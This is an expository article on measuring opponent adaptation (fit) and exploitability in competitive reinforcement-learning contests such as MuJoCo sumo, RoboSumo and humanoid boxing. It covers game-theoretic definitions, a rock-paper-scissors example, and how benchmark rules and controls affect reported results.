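# Measuring opponent adaptation and exploitability in continuous-control competitions

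## Two questions about an agent that adapts

In continuous control, a branch of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), an agent acts by choosing real numbers, usually the torques on the joints of a simulated body. Much of the research uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Researchers can turn such a simulation into a competition by giving two agents opposite rewards. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) split a single robot between two agents, rewarding one when the robot moved forward and the other when it moved backward.

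An agent in a contest like this can keep learning after its main training ends. It plays some games against one opponent, learns that opponent's habits and adjusts its own play to suit. Shen and How describe the danger as overfitting, meaning that play that suits one opponent very closely may be easy for a different opponent to beat. Testing the agent therefore involves two questions. The first is how much better it now does against the target opponent, the one it had the chance to learn from, and this is called its fit. The second is how much the most damaging opponent could win from it, which is called its exploitability. Both measures rest on a few ideas from game theory.

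### The game and its value

The usual model of such a contest is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, a reward, and a number of steps. At every step both players see the state and act simultaneously. One player then gains the reward, the other loses the same amount, and the game moves to its next state. In a physics simulator, the state is the positions and velocities of the bodies, an action is a list of torques, and the physics engine computes the next state.

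A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far. The expected return $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average total reward the agent under test collects when it plays policy $\pi$ and its opponent plays $\sigma$. The opponent's expected return is then $-u(\pi,\sigma)$.

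A best response to a fixed opponent is a policy that earns the most against it. A fixed opponent is in effect part of the environment, so the search for a best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also secures the highest return that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. That return is the value of the game:

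$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_\sigma \max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that equilibrium policies exist in games of this kind with discounted rewards, as *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) recounts. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) cites a 1970 extension to continuous actions by Maitra and Parthasarathy. The extension covers compact (closed and bounded) action sets, such as torques with a limit, under some further conditions.

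### Exploitability and fit

The exploitability of a policy is the gap between the value of the game and what the policy earns against its worst opponent:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any policy that guarantees less. Some papers also use the word for a set of policies, one for each player, but they define it differently. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses it for the sum of what all players could gain by switching to a best response, also known as NashConv, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides that sum by the number of players. The same pair of policies can therefore have two published values, one twice the other. Here the word refers to a single policy, as in the formula.

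For fit, let $\pi_0$ be the agent's policy before it adapts, $\pi_1$ its policy afterwards, and $\tau$ the target opponent:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{u(\pi_1,\tau)-u(\pi_0,\tau)}{\max_\pi u(\pi,\tau)-u(\pi_0,\tau)}$$

A fit of 0 means the agent gained nothing by adapting, and a fit of 1 means it now does as well as any agent could against this opponent. The fit is negative if adapting made the agent do worse, and it has no meaning if the agent was already playing a best response.

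The division matters because some opponents can be exploited for more than others. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) tests adaptive players of Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker. In one of its sets of opponents, a best response can win 0.20 chips a hand from the least exploitable and 1.84 from the most exploitable. A gain of 0.20 is therefore all that can be won from the former but only about 11% of what can be won from the latter. Other work uses similar scales. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides a poker agent's winnings from each opponent by what a best response would win. Shen and How use a scale where 1 is the performance of an agent trained directly against the target, and 0 is that of an agent trained against a varied group of opponents with no knowledge of the target.

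### A worked example in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose the target opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.25 a game. Always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response. But an agent that always plays paper loses 1 a game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

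An agent can also partially adapt by playing paper with probability $p$ and otherwise choosing uniformly. Uniform play earns zero on average against any opponent, so the agent earns an average of $0.25p$ from the target and loses an average of $p$ to a scissors player. If it started from uniform play, its fit is $0.25p/0.25 = p$, and its exploitability is also $p$. Uniform play itself ($p=0$) scores zero on both because no opponent can beat it on average and it gains nothing from an opponent's weakness, however obvious.

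| Rock / paper / scissors | Return against the target | Fit, from a uniform start | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 (p = 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The strategies in the two middle rows both play paper two thirds of the time, but the second is better on both scores. It never plays scissors, which loses to this target, and it plays rock often enough to punish an opponent who switches to scissors. So how exploitable an agent becomes at a given level of fit depends on how it adapts. Methods such as the restricted Nash response look for ways to adapt that add little exploitability. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes that method as giving up a little exploitation for a large cut in exploitability.

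Whether adapting makes an agent easier to beat also depends on where it starts. An agent that begins by always playing scissors loses 0.25 a game to this target. If it learns to play uniformly, its exploitability drops from 1 to 0, and its fit is 0.5 because it has closed half the distance to the best response. Adapting tends to make an agent easier to beat when it starts near equilibrium, because it has to leave the equilibrium to win more.

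Rock-paper-scissors is extreme in that equilibrium play gains nothing from a bad opponent. In many games, a bad opponent's own mistakes make it lose to equilibrium play. When Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium policy against a weak learned agent, the policy took 30% of the available winnings in Leduc poker and 87% in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Adaptation could therefore add little in Liar's Dice.

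The trade-off also describes a single fixed policy, not an agent that keeps learning. Liu and colleagues give the example of an opponent who plays rock for the first half of a long match and paper for the second. A player who learns can profit from this, while uniform play averages zero. In one-step games, some learning rules (procedures that use past games to choose the next policy) do nearly as well over a long match as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Such a rule profits from a weak fixed opponent and still averages close to the value of the game against a strong one, even if many of the policies it uses are exploitable.

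Learning to beat a fixed opponent can take much longer in games with more steps. Liu and colleagues prove that in some small Markov games, a learner that sees only the opponent's actions cannot do this within a practical number of episodes. The opponent in these games plays one fixed, history-dependent policy, and the learner's shortfall can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is of the order of $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. This is a worst case, with an opponent constructed for the purpose, but it means that an agent is not guaranteed to learn to beat a fixed opponent quickly unless that opponent also reacts only to the current state.

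### What changes in continuous control

Everything in the rock-paper-scissors table came from checking three pure strategies. Small card games are larger, but exact computation is still possible. *StratFormer* (2026) computes exact best responses and exploitability in a version of poker with 936 information sets (situations that a player can tell apart). Exact computation isn't possible for a torque controller, because its policy is a neural network with real-valued weights and nobody can list all the alternative policies.

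A best response therefore has to come from training. To estimate exploitability, researchers train an exploiter, an opponent whose sole purpose is to beat the agent under test, and record what it wins. If $\hat\sigma$ is the strongest exploiter they find, then

$$v^* - u(\pi,\hat\sigma) \le \text{exploitability}(\pi)$$

because a stronger one may exist. The estimate can even fall below zero, which true exploitability never does. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, report negative figures for some policies in Blotto, a game of dividing forces between battlefields, and put them down to best responses that they had trained with a standard learning algorithm.

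Fit has the same problem because its denominator depends on a trained best response to the target. If that response is weaker than the true best response, the denominator is too small and any positive fit comes out too high. Weak training therefore makes the agent look both better adapted and less exploitable than it is.

In a symmetric contest, with identical bodies and mirrored starting positions, the value of the game $v^*$ is zero, since neither side has an advantage. Many contests are asymmetric, with one player shooting and the other defending, or the two controlling different parts of a robot, and the value is then usually unknown. Timbers and colleagues point out that computing it is in general as hard as computing an optimal policy. They also note that for a pair of policies, one for each side, the two unknown values cancel when the exploitabilities are added, so NashConv needs only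 the two best responses. That does not help with an agent that plays one side only. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, face a similar problem in large poker games, where they replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's own strategy. In an asymmetric physical contest even that worst case can't be determined, so the figure to report is the worst return that any exploiter found.

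The change in exploitability from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ does not depend on $v^*$. It is the worst-case return before adapting minus the worst-case return after it, so $v^*$ cancels. However, both worst cases are estimates. If the exploiter used before adaptation is weaker than the one used after it, exploitability can appear to rise solely because the exploiters were trained differently.

Physical contests can also require randomness that ordinary controllers do not produce. Kubíček and colleagues give the examples of a penalty kick and a tennis serve, where players must commit before they see what the other does, and a player who always makes the same choice is easy to exploit. Controllers commonly draw each action from a single bell curve (a Gaussian), which cannot come close to an equilibrium strategy of choosing −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Kubíček and colleagues ran their tests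 on card games and Blotto, not simulated bodies, and in three of the four multi-step games the single-Gaussian learner could not represent the equilibrium adequately. Such an agent may well be exploitable before it has adapted to anyone, which is a good reason to measure exploitability before adaptation as well as after.

### Three ways of adapting

Agents can change their play between games through quite different mechanisms. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods for fast adaptation into three groups, and the same grouping applies to contests if each opponent counts as a new task.

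An agent can update its weights by gradient steps. It plays some episodes, estimates which small change to the weights would have raised its return, and makes that change. This is slow from an arbitrary starting point. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains the initial weights across many tasks so that one or a few steps are enough. Beck and colleagues note that such an agent can update only after it has collected full episodes, but that under certain conditions it can learn tasks unlike any in its training.

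An agent can also adapt through memory while its weights stay fixed. In RL², a recurrent network takes in states, actions and rewards, and its internal state carries over from one episode to the next, so the same weights produce different behaviour after ten games than after one. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) applies this idea to an agent that learns to exploit opponents without changing its parameters. An agent with memory can react within a single episode, but according to Beck and colleagues, it is weak on tasks outside the range it trained on. In a contest, such a task would be an opponent with an unfamiliar style.

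The third way is to model the opponent explicitly. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the simplest version. If the opponent has played 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors in 100 games, the agent estimates the opponent's probabilities as 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, and plays more scissors. In MuJoCo, Shen and How train a network to imitate the target's recorded actions, then train their agent against the imitation. A model can get a lot out of little data, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions. For example, an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in strict order plays each a third of the time. A model that only counts frequencies would find no weakness in that opponent, even though a player who remembers the previous move could win every game.

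The adaptation mechanism also determines how to test a snapshot, which is the agent's policy frozen at one moment. For an agent that learns by gradient steps, a copy of the weights is enough. A memory agent with frozen weights continues to adapt, including to the exploiter used to measure it, unless the tester also resets its internal state before each game. An agent with an opponent model is frozen only if both the model and the policy that responds to it stop updating.

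## The simulated contests and how their rules shape the result

Fit and exploitability both depend on the average return $u(\pi,\sigma)$, which depends on the rules of the contest. A different rule for draws or falls can change both scores even if the policies stay the same. Most published tests use one of a few simulated contests, which differ in what an agent sees, what it controls and what counts as a win.

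### Races, penalty kicks and sumo

In 2018, Trapit Bansal and colleagues created a set of two-player games in MuJoCo. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, later used most of them to attack trained agents. Each player controls the joints of its own robot, usually a humanoid. It observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The games are:

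- You shall not pass: two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- Run to goal: the set-up is the same, but both players are runners and the first to reach the far side wins.
- Kick and defend: this is a penalty shoot-out. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed within 3 units of the goal.
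- Sumo: two humanoids, or two four-legged "Ant" robots, meet in a round arena. A player wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen.

Run to goal and sumo are symmetric, but the other two games give the players different roles, so a 50% win rate has no special meaning in them. Gleave and colleagues found that goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all still won 30% to 50% of penalties. A goalkeeper with a 40% win rate may therefore be no better than one that does nothing. In sumo and you shall not pass, players that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

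The rules also determine which strategies an exploiter can win with. A goalkeeper or blocker wins whenever the other player fails, and the exploiters that Gleave and colleagues trained for these roles never stood up. In sumo, where a player who falls loses immediately, the exploiter learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring.

In the original sumo game, the result was a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues dropped this rule so that an exploiter could win without contact. An agent that topples over when it sees a strange posture would look much less exploitable with the rule than without it.

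### RoboSumo and the weight of its robots

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RoboSumo to test agents that adapt to an opponent between rounds. An agent can be a four-legged Ant, a six-legged Bug or an eight-legged Spider, and its policy sends two control signals to each leg. An agent wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. A game lasts at most 500 time steps.

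An agent observes its own position, joint angles and velocities, and the forces on its body. It sees only the position and orientation of its opponent's torso and the forces acting on that torso, not the opponent's legs or speed. This keeps the observations in the same format whatever body the opponent has, but it makes RoboSumo slightly different from the Markov game described earlier, in which both players see the whole state. A single observation doesn't show whether the opponent is charging or retreating. An agent with memory can work this out, which gives it an advantage before it has learned anything about a particular opponent.

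The three bodies were not equally good at sumo. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained each of them by self-play (practice against copies of itself) for the same number of iterations, then matched them against each other without adaptation. With every mass set to 10, the Bug won 90.2% of its games against the Spider. The Ant won 83.6% against the Spider but only 25.2% against the Bug. The researchers made the weaker bodies heavier and repeated the procedure until the win rates were nearly equal. The final masses were 13 for the Ant, 10 for the Bug and 39 for the Spider, which brought the win rates in the three pairings to between 50.6% and 51.7%.

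Without mass calibration, a high win rate could come from a good body or from good adaptation. Suppose an adaptive Ant wins 35% of its games against a Bug. That is about 10 points better than a non-adaptive Ant does with the original masses, but about 16 points worse than a non-adaptive Ant does with the calibrated masses. The formula for fit partly corrects for this by subtracting the return before adaptation. But a Bug that already beats Spiders 90% of the time has at most 10 points left to gain, so a small measurement error makes a large difference to its fit.

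Calibration balanced only one type of policy, a recurrent network, after one amount of training. A different policy might make better use of the Spider's extra weight, so equal win rates don't show that the value of an Ant–Spider game is zero. Even a match between identical bodies doesn't guarantee a value of zero, because RoboSumo's rewards are not zero-sum.

### What a draw costs

RoboSumo gives the winner +2000 and the loser −2000, and in a draw each side gets −1000. The rewards in a decisive game add up to zero, while those in a draw add up to −2000. If the agent wins with probability $w$, loses with probability $l$ and draws with probability $d$, the average rewards are

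$$\text{agent: } 2000(w-l)-1000d \qquad \text{opponent: } 2000(l-w)-1000d$$

The penalty for draws encourages both sides to take risks. Suppose an agent is heading for a draw but could try an all-out attack that wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses. The attack's expected reward is $2000p-2000(1-p)$, which is better than the −1000 for a draw whenever $p$ is above 25%. If the reward for a draw were zero, $p$ would have to be above 50%.

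Other contests have milder penalties. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) built their own versions of sumo and fencing for Ant robots, a boxing match for humanoids, and air hockey for two robot arms. The last column of the table gives the chance of success above which an all-out attack is better than a draw, ignoring the smaller rewards players collect along the way.

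| Contest | Win / loss | Draw (each side) | Attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSumo | ±2000 | −1000 | 25% |
| Humanoid boxing (Rho and colleagues) | ±30 | −5 | 41.7% |
| Ant sumo and fencing (Rho and colleagues) | ±20 | −3 | 42.5% |
| Air hockey (Rho and colleagues) | ±80 | 0 | 50% |

Draw penalties also complicate the search for an exploiter. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that earns the most reward also lowers the agent's reward the most, but in RoboSumo these can be different opponents. For example, one exploiter might win half its games and lose the other half, while another wins 20% and draws the rest. The first averages 0 and the second −400, so training on RoboSumo's own reward would favour the first. But the agent averages 0 against the first and −1200 against the second. Scoring wins as 1, losses as −1 and draws as 0 makes the game zero-sum again, so the second exploiter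 both earns more and lowers the agent's score more.

Win rates don't distinguish draws from losses. Rho and colleagues played their final policies against earlier versions of the same policies. Against more recent versions, the final policies won less often and drew more often, which would look like more losses if only win rates were reported. They also report that wins and draws together stayed above 50% against every earlier version. This is a fairly weak test, since any policy would get at least 50% on that measure against an identical copy of itself.

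### Rewards during play and the length of a game

Learning from a reward that comes only at the end of a game is hard, so most of these contests add smaller rewards along the way. RoboSumo rewards an agent for moving towards its opponent and for hitting it, and penalises it while the opponent stays near the centre of the ring. Both agents can earn the approach reward at once, so these added rewards aren't zero-sum either. Agents still receive them during testing and can learn from them. An adaptive agent might therefore learn to hit a particular opponent harder without raising its win rate.

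Al-Shedivat and colleagues also discount rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step. At the start of a game, a win at step 100 is worth about 1,210 points and a win at step 500 about 160. The penalty for losing shrinks in the same way, so an agent that can't win still gains by delaying its loss.

The time limit can change the result. A shorter limit turns some slow wins into draws in sumo and into wins for the blocker in You Shall Not Pass. Game length also affects how much an agent can learn per game. Ten full games of RoboSumo provide 5,000 steps of experience, but ten games that end in an early fall provide far fewer, so adaptation budgets are easier to compare in steps than in games.

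### Two policies in one body

Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a single robot among several policies. Each policy controls and observes its own joints, and can also observe some neighbouring joints if the settings allow it. In the original benchmark, the policies cooperate and share one reward. Shen and How's forward-against-backward contest uses the same kind of division but has the policies compete. It has no knockout or finish line, so the score is a running total of reward and no rule for draws is needed.

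When two players share a body, the opponent's torques act on the agent's own body at every step, whereas in sumo an agent can keep its distance for a while. Neither player can knock the other down without falling too. The players also control different limbs, and whoever has the more useful joints has an advantage. RoboSumo's method of adding weight to the weaker side can't correct this because both sides carry the same weight, although a tighter torque limit for the stronger side might. Without such a correction, it makes sense to test the agent in both positions and report each result separately.

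Dividing one body between two agents also makes it harder to find out why an exploiter wins. When each agent has its own body, a tester can hide the opponent's position from the agent without changing the physics, as Gleave and colleagues did. If the exploiter then stops winning, it must have been relying on what the agent saw. In a shared body, the opponent's joints move the agent's own torso, so a tester cannot cleanly hide the opponent while keeping its physical effect.

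### Boxing, and the problem of falling over

Two boxing simulators from 2026 use the same humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, but have opposite rules about falling. In the version by Rho and colleagues, each policy controls 23 joints and each boxer starts with 100,000 hit points. A punch to the torso or head removes points in proportion to the square of the glove's speed, and the boxer with more points left after 15 seconds wins. The policy observes both robots' joints and gloves, both hit-point totals and the time remaining.

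In this version, a fall voids the round, and the boxer who fell receives a 3-point reward penalty, compared with 30 points for losing the round. A boxer who is well behind would therefore do better to fall than to keep fighting. Rho and colleagues don't describe any agent doing this, but the incentive is a good reason to report the share of void rounds alongside the win rate.

In the other simulator, from *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the bout ends as soon as a robot touches the ground with anything other than its feet, and that robot loses. Punches don't count towards the result. These differences matter when policies move between simulators, as in the *HoloBoxing* (2026) league, which puts boxers from both projects under one referee without retraining them.

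When a fall ends the bout, a robot with poor balance loses before its tactics matter. Policies that control the G1's 29 joints directly have this problem, because most combinations of joint positions make the robot fall. RoboStriker avoids it by restricting what the policy can do. The researchers first trained a controller to imitate recordings of professional boxers. They then compressed the controller's movements into a latent space, where a list of 32 numbers represents a movement. The boxing policy chooses only these numbers, and a trained decoder turns them into targets for the 29 joints. The only information the policy receives about the opponent is the position of its own robot's fists relative to the opponent's torso, and of the opponent's fists relative to its own robot's torso.

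Yin and colleagues compared RoboStriker with eight alternatives. It won every bout against a policy trained by self-play to control the joints directly, and 92.5% against a similar policy with an added reward for moving like the recorded boxers. Both balance and tactics affect these win rates. Matches between policies that share the decoder are a better test of tactics, and RoboStriker won those by smaller margins. It won 76.2% of bouts against a policy trained only against its opponent's latest version, and 68.5% against one trained against a random mix of past versions. The size of the latent space also affects the result. A version with 64 dimensions instead of 32 won only 39.2% of its bouts against the standard one.

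The other two tactical measures come from bouts against a single opponent, the policy trained only against the latest version. RoboStriker landed 68.5% of its punches on this opponent and was within striking distance and facing it 82.4% of the time. Neither figure measures how RoboStriker would do against a boxer with a different style.

An earlier version of *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same win rates but describes them as averages over 20 bouts, while the later version describes 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts each. The later description is more plausible, because 20 bouts that each end in a win or a loss can only produce multiples of 5%, not a win rate such as 68.5%. The standard error of that rate would be about 10 percentage points with 20 independent bouts and less than 0.2 with 81,920. Both standard errors cover only the variation between bouts, and a second training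 run might produce a stronger or weaker boxer.

The earlier version also lists the training rewards. Landing a clean punch has a weight of 50, taking one has −8, and the outcome of the bout has only 0.3. The policy therefore trains mainly to land punches, although the published win rates depend on who falls first. An exploiter trained on the same rewards would learn to trade punches. Finding the worst-case win rate would require an exploiter whose reward depends on falls.

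The latent space also limits what a test of exploitability can show. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all opponent policies and $\Sigma_Z$ the smaller set of those that act through the decoder. Then

$$\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma_Z}u(\pi,\sigma)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Even a perfect search of the latent space finds only the most damaging opponent that moves like the recorded boxers. It gives no upper bound on how much an opponent outside that space could win, for example by tackling. Yin and colleagues argue that their training approaches an equilibrium, given certain assumptions about how well each side responds to the other, but they claim this only for movements that the decoder can produce. Rho and colleagues restrict their boxers further, because the part of the policy that plans the fight picks one of six learned skills every ten steps. An exploiter limited to the same six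 skills would search an even smaller set.

The two opponents with direct control of their joints were not limited to RoboStriker's latent space, but they had not trained against RoboStriker and had worse balance, so their defeats are weak evidence of how it would do in the worst case. A proper test would need an exploiter that can stay upright reliably and still make movements that the decoder can't produce. The exploiter could start from RoboStriker's own policy and add corrections to each joint. Yin and colleagues report no exploiter trained against the finished policy, either inside the latent space or outside it.

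## Measuring fit to a specific opponent

The boxing results compare policies that were no longer changing. A test of fit has to let the agent play the target opponent, learn from those games and then play that opponent again. The RoboSumo experiments of Al-Shedivat and colleagues show what such a test can measure and which controls it needs.

### The iterated adaptation game

In their test, an episode is one bout of sumo, a round is a fixed number of episodes, and a match is a long series of rounds between the same two players. The researchers call the whole procedure an iterated adaptation game. It works as follows:

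1. The agent trains by self-play or against a fixed collection of opponents.
2. The tester picks an opponent from a separate collection, so the agent has never met it.
3. The two play a round, and whoever wins the majority of the episodes wins the round.
4. Both players may update their policies before the next round.
5. The player with the majority of rounds, by a margin of at least 5%, wins the match.

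For the main experiment, the researchers replaced the learning opponent with a scripted one. They trained an Ant, a Bug and a Spider by self-play and saved each policy after every training iteration. The opponent started the match at version 700 and moved to a later version each round, as if it were learning. The agent also started from version 700 of its own training. A match had 100 rounds of 3 episodes each, so the agent could learn from at most 300 episodes. The researchers repeated each match 100 times.

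The opponent had far more practice between versions, with 90 episodes of self-play per iteration. (The paper's appendix puts a training epoch at 32,000 episodes. This is probably a slip for time steps, since 90 episodes last at most 45,000 steps.)

Some agents adapted through memory, using RL². Others simply continued training during the match with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm that had trained all the agents. The researchers' own method was a version of MAML that prepares an agent for an opponent who keeps changing. During training, the agent plays version $i$ of an opponent and takes three gradient steps from its initial weights $\theta$:

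$$\phi^0=\theta,\qquad \phi^m=\phi^{m-1}-\alpha_m\nabla L_i(\phi^{m-1}),\quad m=1,2,3$$

Here $L_i$ is the negative of the reward against version $i$, and the $\alpha_m$ are step sizes. The agent then plays version $i+1$ with the weights $\phi^3$, and training adjusts $\theta$ and the step sizes to maximize its reward against that version. The agent therefore learns an update that suits the opponent's next version rather than the one it has just played.

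In a match, each of these "meta-updates" starts again from $\theta$, because chaining the updates together made training unstable. The agent reuses experience from a store of 75 episodes (25 rounds), some of which may come from long-outdated versions of the opponent.

### What the RoboSumo matches showed

In most pairings, the meta-learning agents raised their win rates within about 100 episodes, while the other agents often did worse as the opponent improved. The table gives the average win rates of agents with a recurrent network over the last 25 rounds, with 95% margins of error.

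| Agent v. opponent | RL² | Continued PPO | Meta-updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant v. Ant | 24.9% ± 5.4 | 30.0% ± 6.7 | 44.0% ± 7.7 |
| Ant v. Bug | 21.0% ± 6.3 | 15.6% ± 7.1 | 34.6% ± 8.1 |
| Ant v. Spider | 24.8% ± 10.5 | 27.6% ± 8.4 | 35.1% ± 7.7 |
| Bug v. Ant | 33.5% ± 6.9 | 26.6% ± 7.4 | 39.5% ± 7.1 |
| Bug v. Bug | 28.6% ± 7.4 | 21.2% ± 4.2 | 43.7% ± 8.0 |
| Bug v. Spider | 45.8% ± 8.1 | 42.6% ± 12.9 | 52.0% ± 13.9 |
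| Spider v. Ant | 40.3% ± 9.7 | 48.0% ± 9.8 | 45.3% ± 10.9 |
| Spider v. Bug | 38.4% ± 7.2 | 43.9% ± 7.1 | 48.4% ± 9.2 |
| Spider v. Spider | 33.9% ± 7.2 | 42.2% ± 3.9 | 46.7% ± 3.8 |

Meta-updates did best in eight of the nine pairings and averaged a 43% win rate, compared with 33% for continued PPO and 32% for RL². However, their lead over the next-best method exceeded the combined margin of error in only three pairings (Ant against Ant, Ant against Bug, and Bug against Bug). They won more than half their episodes in only one pairing. Draws also lower the win rate, so a rate below half doesn't necessarily mean they lost more than they won.

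The ranking depended on how many episodes the agents could play per round. The researchers repeated the experiment with between 3 and 90 episodes a round, running each match 20 times. Above about 50 episodes, agents that continued training with PPO learned to compete with their opponents. Meta-updates performed about the same at every setting. Each meta-update takes three steps from the same starting point, so more data can make the steps more accurate but can't move the policy much further from that point.

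The researchers also held a tournament among 105 agents, which differed in body, network, adaptation method and amount of training. They drew 1,000 random pairings, let both sides adapt over 100 rounds of 3 episodes, and rated the agents with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from wins, losses and draws. Meta-learners had the highest ratings for each combination of body and network. The top two were a Bug with 31.7 and an Ant with 30.8. But an Ant that didn't adapt scored 28.4, and the ratings implied that the best meta-learning Ant would beat it only 62% of the time. Agents played an average of about 19 matches, and a single rating can't show which opponents an agent does well against.

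Meta-learning also worked less well against opponents that changed quickly. In a separate experiment with Ants, the researchers trained a meta-learner against an opponent that took between 1 and 10 learning steps per iteration. The meta-learner reached a non-negative reward by the end of training only when the opponent took 4 steps or fewer.

### Scripted opponents and opponents that learn

The opponents in the main experiment improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "contrived setup" because the opponent's updates come from games the agent didn't play in. If the agent's new style leaves it open to a simple counter, a scripted opponent will use that counter only by accident. The test can therefore measure fit to a changing opponent, but it can't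 show whether the adaptation made the agent easier to exploit. The tournament opponents did respond to the agent, but they had only 3 episodes a round to learn from, and none of them trained solely to beat it.

These early results have been difficult to reproduce. Kim, Liu and colleagues found that training in RoboSumo was very sensitive to the balance between its rewards. They could not reproduce the original results with the default settings, so they tested their method on other tasks, including one where two cooperating agents control a simulated cheetah, one moving the front legs and the other the back legs.

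Two years later, some of the same researchers did get results in RoboSumo with two Ants that learned from each other's play. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) introduced FURTHER, a method that predicts how the opponent will learn and maximises the average reward over the long run. Across 20 random seeds, FURTHER won 63.9% of the time against MASAC, which assumes that the opponent's policy will stay the same, and 60.6% against LILI, which models the opponent's learning but gives less weight to distant rewards.

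These figures aren't comparable with the 2017 win rates, because the 2022 version gave 5 points for a win instead of 2,000 and the opponents were learning as they played. The percentages also average over the entire interaction, so they don't show whether FURTHER learned faster or ended up stronger. An agent that was better at sumo in general would also win more often, even if it learned nothing about this particular opponent.

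Other projects in physical contests aim for one policy that does well against many opponents. *DiffFP* (2025) tests whether policies trained by fictitious play (learning to beat a mixture of an opponent's past strategies) generalise to opponents they have not met. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), a drone trains against a set of frozen opponents and more often faces those it loses to, but its observations don't identify its current opponent. Yin and colleagues likewise trained their humanoid boxer against a mixture of past strategies. Good results against a new opponent show that a policy is robust, while fit is the further gain from playing that opponent repeatedly. To measure fit, a tester could train the finished policy against one of the frozen opponents from such projects for a set number of episodes, then compare it with an unchanged copy.

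### The controls that a fit score needs

The most basic control is an unchanged copy of the agent, and it matters most when the opponent is improving. Suppose an agent wins 40% of its episodes at both the start and the end of a match, but an unchanged copy wins only 25% against the final version of the opponent. Adaptation raised the agent's win rate against that version by 15 percentage points. If the best response to that version would win 70%, the largest possible gain was 45 points, so the fit is 15/45, or a third. The copy and the best response both have to face the same version of the opponent as the agent does. The RoboSumo table can't support this calculation because it has no column for agents that don't adapt or for the best achievable result.

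The frozen copy can be a weak baseline. In another experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues, a six-legged robot gradually lost the use of two legs over seven episodes. The meta-learner did worse than the other agents in the first episode, was about even with them after one or two more, and was well ahead by the sixth and seventh. Its initial weights are a good starting point for learning but not an especially good policy, so comparing it only with its frozen copy would exaggerate the benefit of adapting. A fairer test also includes an agent that was not designed to adapt but has the same body, network and amount of training.

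The best achievable result usually comes from an oracle, an agent that trains directly against the target opponent for as long as it needs. In *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (2023), Wu, Tang and colleagues trained oracles for a pursuit game in which three slow predators chase one faster prey. When their agent controlled the predators, the oracle scored 34.3, a self-play agent scored 29.7, and one of their adapted agents scored 34.7. With self-play as the baseline, that adapted agent has a fit of 5.0/4.6, or about 1.09. True fit can't exceed 1, so either the oracle was not a best response or the difference is noise. The oracle's score had a margin of ±6.2, which is larger than the 4.6-point gap between the oracle and the baseline. An oracle therefore needs several training runs and enough time to stop improving, and if it barely beats the baseline, the gap is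 too small to measure fit.

A fit score also needs a stated adaptation budget, including how many steps the agent plays and whether it sees the opponent's actions. Computing time should be counted separately, because an agent might learn from five recorded games and then run millions of simulated steps to work out how to use them.

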